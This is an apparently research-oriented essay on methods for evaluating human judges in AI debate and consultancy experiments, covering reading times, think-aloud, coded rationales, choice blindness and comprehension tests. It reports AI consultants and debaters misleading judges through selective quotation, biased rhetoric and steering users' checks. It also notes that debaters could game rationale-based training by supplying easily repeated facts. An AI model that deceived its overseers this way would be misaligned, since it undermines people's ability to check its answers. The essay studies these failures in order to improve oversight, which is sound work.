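Mouse tracking is probably less useful for debates. If a judge's cursor starts towards B's answer and then swerves to A's, researchers usually infer that she was torn between them. This inference makes sense for quick choices, because people can still be deciding while their hand moves. But a judge who has just read several long speeches may well have decided before she reaches for the mouse.

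### Two judges with the same reading time

A very short reading time is evidence that a judge did not read the debate properly. Khan and colleagues' debates could run to 900 words, which take nearly four minutes to read at 240 words per minute, so a judge who voted after 20 seconds would not have read all of a debate that long. A long reading time is much harder to interpret, because the judge may be checking every step, rereading a paragraph that confused her, or doing something else.

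Michael and colleagues let participants log in and take their turns whenever they liked. One judge complained that a debater had provided no evidence about an arms sale, then realised that the evidence had been there all along and apologised: "not sure where I was mentally last week". The time between those two turns is a poor measure of how long the judge spent thinking.

Suppose two officials, Ruth and Helen, judge the same debate about the bridge. Debater B quotes a sentence from page 12 about severe corrosion and says it describes a girder. Debater A says it describes the handrail. Either official can open the page with one click.

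| | Ruth | Helen |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the speeches | 4 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Reading page 12 | 1½ minutes | 0 |
| Rereading A's reply | ½ minute | 0 |
| Verdict | Lorry cannot cross | Lorry cannot cross |

Ruth and Helen took the same total time and reached the same verdict, but only Ruth could have found out for herself what the sentence describes. Helen must have had some other reason to believe B, perhaps a poor one, such as B's vocabulary, or a fairly good one, such as A changing the subject when B asked for the next sentence.

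Ruth's click is weaker evidence than it looks that she evaluated the dispute. In a hypothetical group, half the judges evaluate the dispute and half follow a surface cue. If 80% of the first half and 30% of the second open the page, then 73% of the judges who open it are evaluating the dispute, as are 22% of those who don't. Researchers don't know the real rates, so they can't work out from clicks alone how many judges evaluated the dispute.

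Researchers could learn more by also recording clicks in an experiment where half the judges get the girder version of page 12, half get the handrail version, and all get the same speeches. Judges cannot know which version they have until they open the page, so the judges who open it should be similar in both groups. If 85% of those who open the girder version turn the lorry away, and 25% of those who open the handrail version do, then the verdict depended on the version for at least 60% of the judges who opened the page. Judges who never open the page have all seen the same material, so their verdicts should differ between the groups only by chance.

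Some experimenters make judges wait for a minimum time before they can move on. This discourages skipping but makes reading time a worse measure. Suppose three judges would have spent 15, 40 and 70 seconds on a speech. With a 60-second minimum, their recorded times are 60, 60 and 70 seconds, so the first judge, who skipped most of the speech, looks the same as the second, who read it quickly. The first judge may have spent the extra 45 seconds looking at her phone. Researchers can recover some of the lost information by recording when each judge first tries to continue. But judges who see a timer can infer how long the researchers expect them to take, which may also affect times above the minimum.

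### Thinking aloud

In a think-aloud study, the judge says whatever she is thinking as she reads. Ericsson and Simon defended this method in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), arguing that people can report the thoughts they are currently attending to, and that saying them aloud need not change them. People who report their thoughts later may have forgotten them and come up with something plausible instead. The researcher should ask only for the thoughts themselves, because a judge who has to explain her thinking may look for reasons she would not otherwise have considered.

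Later evidence mostly supports this distinction. *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies that compared people who spoke during a task with people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance, but describing or explaining one's thoughts improved it. Speaking also tended to slow people down, so researchers should not rely on reading times from think-aloud sessions. Despite the near-zero average effect, thinking aloud could still affect how people judge debates, because a judge who has to keep talking while a researcher listens may feel that she ought to sound critical.

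A judge can't report an influence she hasn't noticed. Most of the judges in Liu and colleagues' study could not say which side's speeches the researchers had altered, so they presumably would not have mentioned the alterations while reading either.

### How people check an AI's answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) combined a think-aloud study with an experiment. The researchers first watched 16 people over video calls as each used ChatGPT to answer three questions, one on general facts, one on health or law, and one on mathematics. Participants could open sources ChatGPT provided but could not search the web themselves. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 cases, and participants accepted nine of these wrong answers. Their average confidence in those nine answers was 6.15 out of 7, compared with 5.97 for the right answers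 they accepted.

The participants then tried the same questions again, with suggestions for follow-up prompts such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. They changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases, but became more confident in 19 and less confident in 8. One reason they gave for feeling surer was that ChatGPT had given the same answer several times.

Across both rounds, participants reached the right answer 11 times when ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. One participant accepted a calculation about grains of rice on a Go board until they found from the sources that ChatGPT had assumed the wrong size of board. In the other four cases there were no sources, and participants succeeded in other ways, such as asking about the same fact repeatedly. In another four cases, participants checked sources but still agreed with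 a wrong answer. It isn't clear how much checking helped, because there were so few cases and participants chose when to check.

It also matters what people look for when they check. One of Recchia and colleagues' participants described researching the questions GPT-4 had suggested to see whether the results agreed with GPT-4's answer. The record of that session would show 20 minutes of diligent research, though the AI being assessed had chosen what to research.

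Kim and colleagues used what they had heard in the think-aloud sessions to design an experiment with 308 people. Each participant answered eight questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers varied whether its responses included an explanation and whether they included links to sources. They recorded whether participants clicked on a source, how long they took, and whether they wrote a follow-up question.

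Explanations made participants more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Before the experiment, one think-aloud participant had hinted at the effect of explanations, saying that the more explanation ChatGPT gave, the more they could rely on it.

Participants who saw an explanation or sources were less likely to write a follow-up question. So a judge may stop asking questions because they understood the argument, or just because they were satisfied to have been given one.

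Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, used something close to an information board. They asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with two evidence documents, which participants had to click to reveal. One group saw only the AI's verdict and its percentage certainty. A second group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

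| | Opened all documents | Used correct verdicts | Used incorrect verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 83% | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explanation of verdict | 57% | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of uncertainty | 55% | 71.4% | 32.1% |

People without an explanation were much more likely to open everything, but they were no better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones ($d'$ is about 1.0 in all three groups if using a verdict counts as accepting it). The explanations referred to the evidence, so the other participants may have learned enough without opening both documents, or many of the extra clicks may not have helped.

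Someone who opens a document can also still rely on a surface cue inside it. One participant usually sided with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although the researchers had deliberately left out the sources' names. Warren and colleagues conclude that the numbers alone made the evidence seem credible.

Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, people clicked on links to outside sources only 10–28% of the time. Other differences between the studies may have contributed to the gap, but opening a box on the same page clearly takes less effort than reading another website. A low rate of checking may therefore be due as much to the interface as to the judge.

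The researchers also changed the design of this experiment after a small think-aloud study. Participants originally had to decide whether each claim was true. After three sessions, the researchers noticed that people often read the evidence and ignored the AI, since they could answer without it. They changed the question to whether to use the AI's verdict and added a five-minute limit. If they had recorded only the answers, they might have mistaken people's ability to read the evidence for an ability to assess the AI.

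### Longer conversations and more mistakes

Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of deference in the conversation logs from Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment, in which people questioned a chatbot before answering test questions, some on factual knowledge and others on long stories.

On the factual questions, conversations that led to a correct answer averaged 4.52 turns, while those that led to a wrong one averaged 5.60 (p = 0.013). Participants were most accurate when they asked the chatbot nothing. Each additional turn was associated with about 7% lower odds of a correct answer (odds ratio 0.93). If a conversation had an 80% chance of leading to a correct answer, one with five more turns would have a chance of about 74%. Participants who restarted the conversation at least once were also less likely to be right. The pattern was the same in a replication with a stronger model, but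 there was no significant relationship on the story questions in either experiment.

These are differences between averages. Conversation length varied a lot, with standard deviations of 3.0 turns for correct answers and 3.5 for wrong ones, so nobody could tell from the length of a single conversation whether the answer was right.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered the factual questions they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest. Participants who knew an answer would have had little reason to ask anything and would usually have been right, while those who didn't know would have asked and then been wrong whenever the chatbot misled them. Shorter conversations would therefore go with more correct answers. This would also explain why the pattern was absent on the story questions, where participants rarely knew the answer independently because they had five minutes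 and could not read the whole story.

Differences in question difficulty could produce the same pattern without any deference. People talk to the chatbot for longer about hard questions because they are still unsure, and they also get hard questions wrong more often. The conversation might even be helping them, but not enough to make up for the difficulty. The conference paper mentions no adjustment for difficulty. The story questions are some evidence against this explanation, since they presumably varied in difficulty too, but the time limit may have kept those conversations to similar lengths.

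Simple deference doesn't fully explain the pattern either. It can explain why people who asked nothing did best. But a participant who only wants the chatbot's answer needs one turn to get it, so deference doesn't explain why someone who took eight turns would do worse than someone who took three.

In both explanations, people had short conversations about questions they found easy. The explanations differ on whether people were evaluating the chatbot's answers in the long ones. Researchers could test this by comparing participants who answered the same question and were equally confident to begin with. They could also check whether participants in long conversations accepted the chatbot's right answers more often than its wrong ones, which deference alone would not produce. The logs show that deference could have contributed to Bowman and colleagues' results, but without such a test they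 don't show how much.

### What judges asked in debates

Participants in these studies each dealt with a single AI system, so the results may not apply to debate. Michael and colleagues' transcripts provide some direct evidence about debate judges. The judge could write up to 750 characters to the debaters each time she revised her probabilities, so readers can see what she asked, what reply she got and how much she then changed her probabilities. Her questions also shaped the debate, because the debaters could see both her questions and her probabilities and adapted to them.

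Debates between people lasted 2.7 rounds on average, compared with 4.0 for human consultancies, 3.8 for AI debates and 4.2 for AI consultancies. Judges learned more per round in the human debates. Sessions seem to have run long when judges struggled to get useful information, so the number of rounds is a poor measure of how careful they were.

Two of the consultancies show how much a judge's verdict can depend on which questions they ask. In the first, the judge had to decide why a Russian spy had sold arms to two Cubans. The consultant argued that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans, when in fact he was using them as scapegoats. The judge asked what evidence a dishonest debater might use for the other answer. The consultant admitted that the Cubans had later been caught with weapons, but stopped quoting just before they claimed that a "fat little Russian" had framed them. The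 judge asked for the beginning and end of the story rather than the next lines, and after 11 rounds was 60% sure of the wrong answer.

In the second, the question was about the main benefit of becoming a "changeling", a person with a body adapted to another planet. The consultant argued for superhuman powers and quoted a phrase about the advantages of changeling bodies. The judge kept asking for the surrounding text. The consultant eventually supplied the words on either side of a gap, and the judge insisted on seeing the missing part, which said that hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling. The judge's probability for the consultant's answer immediately fell from 40% to 10%, and the final verdict was correct.

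The judge asked for a specific passage, got it and revised the estimate at once, which is good evidence that the content of the story changed the judge's mind. But the judge also held the consultant's evasiveness about quotations against it, so the verdict did not rest only on the passage. Michael and colleagues chose both transcripts as illustrations, so the transcripts don't show how often judges behaved like this.

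Judges' questions can also reflect training. The team held feedback sessions where participants discussed tactics, such as asking for the text around a quotation, asking for passages from the beginning and end of the story, and asking an AI debater about the other answer. A judge who has learned these tactics may use them routinely, even when nothing in the argument has made her suspicious. Asking about the other answer worked partly because the AI debaters often revealed which answer was correct, so a judge could find the truth without following the argument.

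Records of when judges stop are also useful. In 25% of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge had stopped after one round, and in 8% the judge had stopped immediately after switching sides. In both cases, the debaters had no chance to respond to the judge's reasoning. The researchers had set a small penalty for another round, so a judge who was 90% confident would gain by continuing if she expected her confidence to rise by just two points. They suspect that judges also took their own time and effort into account. A judge may therefore stop because she is convinced, or because she doesn't want to spend more time and effort. The researchers classified only the wrong verdicts in this way, so it is unclear whether stopping early made mistakes more likely.

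The paper also includes randomly selected transcripts. In one, the judge asked a debater for evidence that a character's grandfather had bought an asteroid. The debater couldn't provide any, and the judge's confidence in the other answer, which was correct, rose from 85% to 91% and then to 99%.

In another debate, the judge was 75% sure of the correct answer after one round. The honest debater then added very little, and the opponent just asked for the judge's vote "because it would make me happy". The judge went up to 99%, commenting only that the debate had taken too long and that the emojis were annoying. The judge may have had a good reason to become more confident, since a debater with nothing left to argue is probably wrong, but the comment didn't include that reason.

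## Judges' own accounts of their reasons

A judge's passing comments may leave out the reason for her verdict, so researchers often ask for it directly. They have her write a short explanation, called a rationale, or rate how much some feature of the debate influenced her. These answers are easy to collect, and a judge who followed the argument can write down what persuaded her. But a judge can, without meaning to mislead anyone, write a sensible rationale that has little to do with how she decided.

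### Collecting the reasons

In their detective-story experiment, Liu and colleagues invited judges to explain their verdict as soon as they had given it. They asked about bias only later, so that judges would not read the debate looking for it. Judges first rated how noticeable any biased debating had been, and those who answered "not at all" got no further questions. The rest said which side had seemed more biased, picked from a list the behaviour they had noticed most in each side, and rated how much biased reasoning had affected their own decision. This last question is very hard to answer, because a judge would have to know how she would have voted if she had read a version of the debate without the biased reasoning.

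Recchia and colleagues asked participants for a few sentences of reasoning on each of their 48 questions. According to the extended version of their paper, the first wave of participants could earn an extra $100 for writing these summaries, and the second wave was required to write them. Optional questions tend to miss people with little to say, but requiring an answer may lead people to give a reason when they didn't have one.

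About two-thirds of Liu and colleagues' judges chose to write an explanation. Among those who did so after reading an altered debate, 62% sided with the altered speeches, compared with about 52% of the judges who left no usable explanation. That difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that people who explain themselves are harder to persuade.

### Coding an explanation

To count reasons, researchers sort them into categories, or codes. Suppose the official with the old bridge writes: "Page 12 says a girder has rusted through. The AI is usually right about bridges. The lorry is simply too heavy." A coder would treat these as three separate statements:

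- The first cites evidence. Somebody could check it without trusting the debater, and it would be useless for defending the opposite verdict.
- The second appeals to the AI's reliability. The official could have written the same sentence if the AI had said that the lorry could cross.
- The third restates the conclusion. It sounds like a reason, but it only repeats that the lorry should not cross.

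The official also hasn't explained why one rusted girder matters. A stricter coder would record separately whether she links the evidence to the verdict, here by working out that three girders carry 30 tonnes and the lorry weighs 34. A judge can copy a fact from the debater she voted for, so citing it is much easier than showing what follows from it.

Coders should work without knowing whether the verdict was right or which version of the debate the judge read. Otherwise, they may interpret a vague sentence as careful reasoning when the judge was right and as a hunch when she was wrong. Complete blinding is difficult because a rationale usually reveals the verdict, and a coder who knows the story will know whether that verdict was correct. Liu and colleagues don't mention blinding when they describe their procedure.

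Two of the researchers coded every explanation independently and then met to settle their differences. They report how often they had agreed before the meeting, but two coders will often agree by chance if one code is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Liu and colleagues don't report it, but their final counts allow an estimate, assuming that both coders used each code about as often as it appears in those counts.

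| What the coders recorded | Agreement | Expected by chance | Estimated κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reason for the verdict | 80% | 24% | 0.74 |
| Task the judge seemed to be doing | 70% | 46% | 0.44 |
| Whether the judge expressed doubt | 81% | 71% | 0.34 |
| Whether the judge mentioned bias or bad reasoning | 80% | 75% | 0.21 |

The coders agreed well about judges' main reasons. They agreed just as often about whether a judge had mentioned bias or bad reasoning, but because most explanations mentioned neither, the coders would have agreed on about three-quarters of them by chance.

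### Physical evidence and the diamond necklace

Liu and colleagues analysed 242 of the judges' explanations, after excluding three that were not in English. The most common main reason was a suspect's opportunity to commit the crime (92 explanations), followed by physical evidence (56) and suspicious behaviour (38). Only 17 mainly assessed the quality of the two sides' arguments, and another 17 gave a hunch or no reason.

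Judges who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% of the others. The researchers suggest that directing judges towards such evidence might help them, though they caution that the stories differed in difficulty. The advantage in fact comes almost entirely from one story:

| Story | Relied on physical evidence | Gave another reason |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond necklace | 29 of 34 right (85%) | 4 of 16 right (25%) |
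| The missing quarterback | 12 of 19 right (63%) | 31 of 41 right (76%) |
| The other two stories | 2 of 3 right | 51 of 129 right (40%) |

In the necklace story, heel marks in the carpet pointed to the culprit. The case against the innocent suspect, a colonel, rested largely on his large pockets, where he could have hidden the necklace. A judge who believed the culprit's accuser would naturally mention the heel marks, and one who blamed the colonel would mention the pockets, which count as opportunity. The code may therefore record little more than which side the judge chose. In the quarterback story, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest.

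Judges tended to side with the altered speeches whatever reasons they gave. They did so in 69% of cases when they relied on physical evidence, 67% when they relied on opportunity and 62% when they relied on behaviour. If the alterations had no effect, about half of all judges should have chosen the altered side. The one apparent exception was the eight judges who pointed to an inconsistency, only two of whom chose the altered side. All eight had judged the quarterback story, and they are too few to show that looking for inconsistencies makes judges less likely to be swayed by the alterations.

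A judge can cite relevant evidence and still be swayed by style. Suppose 100 judges read a plain debate between A and B, 50 vote for each side, and each judge cites the best evidence from the side they voted for. Another 100 read a version in which B uses jargon, and 59 vote for B. All 59 cite B's best evidence, and all of them did have it in mind. The jargon added about nine votes for B, perhaps by making the evidence seem weightier, but no one could tell from the judges' written reasons which votes those were.

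One of Liu and colleagues' judges preferred the side that "highlights the colonel's baggy suit with large pockets". The researchers had made that side's speeches wordier, but the pockets were in the story, and the judge may well have found them convincing in a shorter speech too. The judge's rationale doesn't show whether the wordiness affected the choice, and the judge probably couldn't tell either.

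### Which side seemed biased

Judges were poor at noticing the alterations even when the questionnaire asked about them. About 55% of those who had read an altered debate reported biased debating, but so did 49% of those who had read an unaltered one. Counting a report of bias as a detection gives a $d'$ of only about 0.17. Among the 297 judges of altered debates, 30% correctly named the altered side and 11% the type of alteration.

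Judges who correctly identified which side's argument was biased had chosen that side less often than the other judges had (48% against 63%, p = 0.014). Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising the bias may have led these judges to discount the argument. If so, training judges to spot rhetorical tricks might protect them.

However, the judges were asked which side was more biased only after they had voted. A judge who has just decided that B is wrong may look back and find B's speeches slanted, even if she didn't notice any bias at the time. The published percentages imply that 46 of the 123 judges who voted against the altered side (37%) later called it the more biased one, compared with 42 of the 174 who voted for it (24%). This difference could arise because noticing bias changed votes or because voting changed which side judges called biased.

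The figures allow a rough check on whether judges noticed the alterations at all. If judges could not detect them, and those who reported bias simply tended to blame the side they had voted against, they should have blamed that side equally often whether or not it was the altered one. Among judges who reported bias and had voted against the altered side, 46 of 61 (75%) blamed the side they had rejected. Among those who had voted for the altered side, at most 61 of 103 (59%) did, because the other 42 blamed the side they had chosen. A gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, so some judges probably did detect something, though perhaps only when the questionnaire made them think back.

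Liu and colleagues could learn more from the 35 judges who reported bias in an unaltered debate. If most of them attributed the bias to the side they had voted against, that would show how strongly judges' verdicts affect their answers about bias. To find out whether recognising a trick protects judges, researchers would need to warn a random half of them before they read the debate. Such a warning may not help, since judges who said they were familiar with the particular bias in their debate were just as likely to follow it.

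### Open deference and unsuccessful searches

Some participants openly say that they deferred to the AI. One participant in Recchia and colleagues' study could not settle a legal question after researching it online, and wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The participant added that the AI was right more often than not, which the researchers had told everyone at the start. This explanation is fairly believable, because people have little reason to invent an account that makes their own research sound useless.

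Other judges treated a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. One gave GPT-4's incorrect answer a probability of 100%, writing that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

Finding nothing against an answer is some evidence for it, but usually weak. To justify going from 75% to 99% sure, a search would have to expose about 97% of wrong answers, even if it never turned up false objections to right ones. A layperson with 20 minutes to research surgery or the law of evidence can hardly expect to search that thoroughly.

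Recchia and colleagues call this a common theme but don't say how many participants reasoned this way. They chose their examples from cases where a participant became more confident in a wrong answer. Someone who checked a right answer and found nothing against it might have given the same explanation, so it would be useful to know how often such explanations accompanied right and wrong answers. The participants also had only one adviser. A debate judge has better reason to become confident when a competent opponent who is trying to win presents no contrary evidence.

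### Whether people know why they decided

A more general objection is that people may not know the causes of their own judgements. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. People sometimes don't notice something that influenced them, and sometimes notice it without realising it had any influence. In one example, shoppers comparing identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but none mentioned its position when explaining their choice. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a response by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an onlooker would.

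Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, observed that hardly anyone had built a programme of experiments on this famous article. They tried to do so with their work on "choice blindness". In the original experiment, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph instead. Participants pointed out the switch on only 13% of those trials. On most of the others, they explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down.

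Detection rates vary widely with the design. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, participants detected 40.5% of 264 changes to their earlier ratings. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, where participants made the kind of choice an eyewitness makes, they detected only 18.9% of 238 changes immediately but 60.9% at some point. The 60.9% figure may mean that people notice more changes than they mention.

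Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested whether people notice when their choice is switched, even if they don't say so. They measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. The 64 participants chose between pairs of pictures on a computer. On 8 of 30 trials, the screen then showed the rejected picture as if it were the chosen one, and participants had five seconds to look at it before explaining "their" choice. Pupils widened on the switched trials whether or not participants reported the switch, and participants later acknowledged noticing switches they had not mentioned. The researchers conclude that people fail to report switches mostly because they are reluctant to speak up.

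Pupil size alone can't show that a person consciously recognised the switch, and people who have just learned of a trick may want to claim they saw through it. Even if Grassi and colleagues are right, their result gives little reason to rely on rationales. A participant who knowingly defends a choice she didn't make, perhaps out of politeness or because she thinks she pressed the wrong key, has still given a false account of her reasons.

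The objection has limits. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who rely on the stocking experiment are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to reveal. Nisbett and Wilson themselves thought that people would report a cause accurately when it was noticeable and a plausible reason for the response. Research on thinking aloud suggests that reports made during a task are less vulnerable to forgetting and reinterpretation than later ones.

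Under Nisbett and Wilson's conditions, the official who did the sum should be able to say that it persuaded her, since she was attending to the numbers and they are an obvious reason to stop a lorry. An official swayed by engineering terms probably won't mention them, because few people think of vocabulary as a reason to close a bridge. She will look for a more plausible reason and settle on the rusted girder. Rationales will therefore tend to overstate the influence of evidence and understate that of style, so they are least reliable for telling which of the two persuaded a judge, the distinction debate researchers most want to draw.

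### Uses for rationales

A rationale is more informative when it reflects badly on the judge. If she writes that she guessed, sided with the AI because it is usually right, or misunderstood the question, researchers have good grounds to doubt that the argument persuaded her. One of Liu and colleagues' judges admitted to "just going with my gut" and to identifying with a suspect's reserved manner. Counting such admissions gives a rough minimum for the number of verdicts reached in these ways, though a modest judge may say she guessed when she had followed part of the argument.

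Rationales can also reveal mistakes in recording the verdict. Recchia and colleagues read participants' notes on the 72 preliminary conversations that ended in a right answer despite the model's error. Four participants seemed to have entered the opposite of what they meant, and a fifth reported already knowing the answer. All five counted as successes in the accuracy figures.

Researchers can learn more by comparing rationales between randomly assigned groups. Suppose page 12 describes a rusted girder in one group's version and a handrail in the other's. If officials in both groups cite the girder equally often, many of them cannot have taken in the page. This comparison works even if officials don't know what caused their verdicts, because they only have to write down what they believe the page says.

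It would be risky to go further and use verdicts for training only when the judge cites good evidence. Debaters would then gain by giving the judge a fact that is easy to repeat, such as the colonel's large pockets, even when their case is false.

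## Tests of comprehension and transfer

A judge can write a plausible rationale without understanding the debate, so researchers can ask questions that have right answers. Comprehension checks test whether the judge understood the task, the material or the argument, while transfer questions test whether she can apply the argument to something the debaters did not discuss.

### Seven questions about one debate

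Take the debate about the 34-tonne lorry again. Debater B's case is the same as before: one of the bridge's four 10-tonne girders has rusted through, which leaves 30 tonnes. Debater A cites the rating of 40 tonnes, says that the rust on page 12 is only on the handrail, and adds that a 36-tonne lorry crossed safely ten years ago. Researchers could ask the official any of these questions, which run roughly from the least demanding to the most:

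| What it tests | Sample question | Right answer | How she could pass without understanding the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | What does the lorry have to cross? | A bridge | Read one sentence |
| Understanding the task | Which debater should you choose? | The one whose answer is correct, even if the other speaks better | Read only the instructions |
| Recall | What rating did A give for the bridge? | 40 tonnes | Remember a number |
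| Restating both sides | What is each debater's case, in words that the debater would accept? | The two cases above | Repeat the debaters' phrases |
| Locating the disputed step | Which fact on page 12 do they disagree about? | Whether the rust is on a girder or the handrail | Notice a contradiction without seeing why it matters |
| Finding a planted flaw | Which of A's points gives little support to its answer, even if true? | The old crossing, because the girder may have rusted since | Distrust anecdotes in general |
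| Transfer | Another bridge has five girders at 9 tonnes each, and one has rusted through. Can the same lorry cross? | Yes, because four girders carry 36 tonnes | Know how to do such sums already |

The order is rough, since an official may forget the 40-tonne figure and still do the sum for the second bridge. The numbers in the transfer question also matter. If each girder carried 8 tonnes, the answer would be no, and an official who had learned only that rusty bridges are dangerous would get it right.

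Some judges could answer a question before reading anything, so researchers need a comparison score, either from before the debate or from a group that never reads it. In *KnowledgeGain* (2026), for example, readers answered questions before and after reading AI-written science news. They scored higher after articles from the researchers' own system than after the baseline articles, but they did not improve significantly more over their starting scores.

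### Comprehension and the verdict

An official could answer all seven questions correctly and still vote "no" only because the model answers "no" when asked directly. She follows the calculation but trusts the model more than her own grasp of engineering. A comprehension test measures what she understood, which she may not have used to reach her verdict.

The judge also doesn't always need to understand much. An official who doesn't know what a girder does could open page 12, see that the rust is on a girder, and conclude that A has misdescribed the report. She would probably fail the transfer question, but her verdict still depends on the evidence, because she would have sided with A if the page had said "handrail". Debate is supposed to work roughly this way, by reducing a hard question to a step the judge can check. Researchers who counted only the verdicts of people who fully understood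 both cases would exclude hers.

A judge who understands the debate can still misunderstand its subject, because she learns only what the debaters tell her. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes a study by Etkin and colleagues in which skilled readers understood AI-generated summaries less accurately than the original text, perhaps because the summaries left out critical details.

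Comprehension tests are most useful alongside an experiment that changes the argument. If judges can explain exactly how a cited page bears on the dispute, but give the same verdict whichever version of the argument they read, misunderstanding cannot be the reason. They are probably deferring or holding on to a prior belief.

### The checks in Liu and colleagues' experiment

Debate researchers have mostly used the easier kinds of check. Liu and colleagues required participants to identify the aim of the task ("choose the side that is accusing the actual culprit") before they could judge a detective story. Anyone who failed twice could not continue.

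After the verdict, judges took a story check with four options. For the necklace story, the right option was that a valuable necklace had gone missing. For every story, the wrong options were that somebody had cancelled a meeting, returned a missing item or written a confession. The researchers also estimated each judge's reading speed and set a limit of 400 words a minute, the top of the range they cite as typical for silent reading.

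Liu and colleagues excluded 31 of the 400 completed submissions, 29 for reading speed and two for failing the story check. Someone who had taken in nothing would pass the story check a quarter of the time by guessing, so two failures suggest about three such people. But the check was very easy, since a judge could pass it by remembering that something had gone missing, without knowing who the suspects were. The 400 submissions also leave out everyone who failed the task check, so the 31 exclusions don't show how many people misunderstood the instructions.

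Judges had a timer as well as a reading-speed limit of 400 words a minute. They had to open the speeches in order, and could mark each one as read only after a countdown that assumed 600 words a minute. A judge who clicked as soon as each countdown ended would have exceeded the limit, but could have passed by taking a long enough break partway through.

The task check tests whether judges understood the task. The story check tests attention and a little recall, and the speed limit catches only people who probably didn't read properly. None of them tests whether judges knew what either side had argued, so the low accuracy in the experiment, about 52%, is hard to interpret. Judges may have lost track of the arguments, or they may have followed them and found the two cases evenly matched. A question about the disputed evidence would have helped distinguish these explanations.

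Liu and colleagues did not preregister the speed limit. Their plan mentioned a comprehension check and an attention check without describing either. The limit is sensible, but it accounts for nearly all the exclusions, so it would be useful to know whether the main result holds with the 29 fast readers included.

### Testing before the verdict

A comprehension question can change a judge's verdict if she answers it first. When researchers ask her whether page 12 describes a girder or a handrail, they reveal that the page matters, and she may go back and read it. Asking her to restate both cases may also help her, since research on thinking aloud has found that people perform better when they have to explain their thoughts. The experiment would then overestimate how accurate judges are without such questions.

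Carro and colleagues gave their attention check between the debate and the final verdict. They asked about an uncontroversial aspect of the subject so that the question would not suggest either answer. This precaution limits what the check can test, because a question about the crux of a debate would almost certainly draw attention to it.

Liu and colleagues' story check came too late to affect the verdict, but their practice round may have affected it. Every participant first judged a short debate and then read feedback explaining how to compare the two sides' evidence and reasoning. Judges without this training might have been easier to persuade.

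If judges take a comprehension test after the verdict, one who has just voted for B may remember B's case better than A's, or describe A's case unfairly. Researchers could give the test to a random half of the judges before the verdict and to the rest afterwards. If taking the test first changes verdicts, the two groups' verdicts should differ, although a small study could easily miss the difference.

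### Excluding the judges who fail

Researchers usually drop people who fail a check, so their results describe only people who would pass it. This does no harm if a developer would screen its own judges the same way, but it can exclude many people. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507. They dropped those who failed the attention check or finished too quickly, and removed others at random because too many participants shared the same prior beliefs, so these figures don't show how many failed the check.

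Exclusions can also create a false result if the experiment affects who passes. Suppose 100 judges read a plain debate and another 100 a version full of jargon. Half of each group are careful readers, who are right 80% of the time, and half are careless readers, who are right 50% of the time. The jargon changes nobody's verdict, so each group of 100 is right 65% of the time.

All 100 judges of the plain debate pass a comprehension check. The jargon makes the check harder, so only the 50 careful readers and 10 of the careless ones pass it in the other group. Among these 60 judges, accuracy is

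$$\frac{50 \times 0.8 + 10 \times 0.5}{60} = 75\%.$$

If the researchers exclude everyone who failed, jargon will seem to have made judges 10 points more accurate.

Excluding judges who read too fast can cause a milder version of this problem. Judging by the timers in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the debates ran from about 610 to 830 words. A judge who spends 100 seconds on any debate would read the shortest at 366 words a minute and stay in the sample, but would read the longest at 498 and be excluded. This probably had little effect on the main result, which compares alterations to one side's speeches with the same types of alteration to the other's, but it could affect a comparison between wordy debates and plain ones. Researchers can avoid the problem by screening judges on a practice debate before assigning them to groups, or check for it by also reporting results for all judges,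 including those excluded.

### Feeling that one understands

People often overestimate their own understanding, which is a good reason to have judges restate an argument instead of rating how well they followed it, even though ratings are easier to collect. Rozenblit and Keil described this overestimation in 2002 as the illusion of explanatory depth. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) reports that their participants felt they knew how things like bicycles and zips worked, but their confidence collapsed when they had to explain them in detail.

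Good explanations can also produce an illusion of understanding. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) discusses evidence that even accurate science videos may lead learners to overestimate how much they have understood, and suggests giving them tasks after the video to show them what they missed.

Some recent studies of AI explanations measure only whether people feel they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at visualisations of an AI system's decision-making, with and without an explanation written by a language model. The explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding and of their trust in the AI, and the analysis suggests that the feeling of understanding accounted for part of the extra trust. People may have understood the system better, but their ratings cannot show that. A debate judge might likewise come to trust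 whichever debater made her feel well informed.

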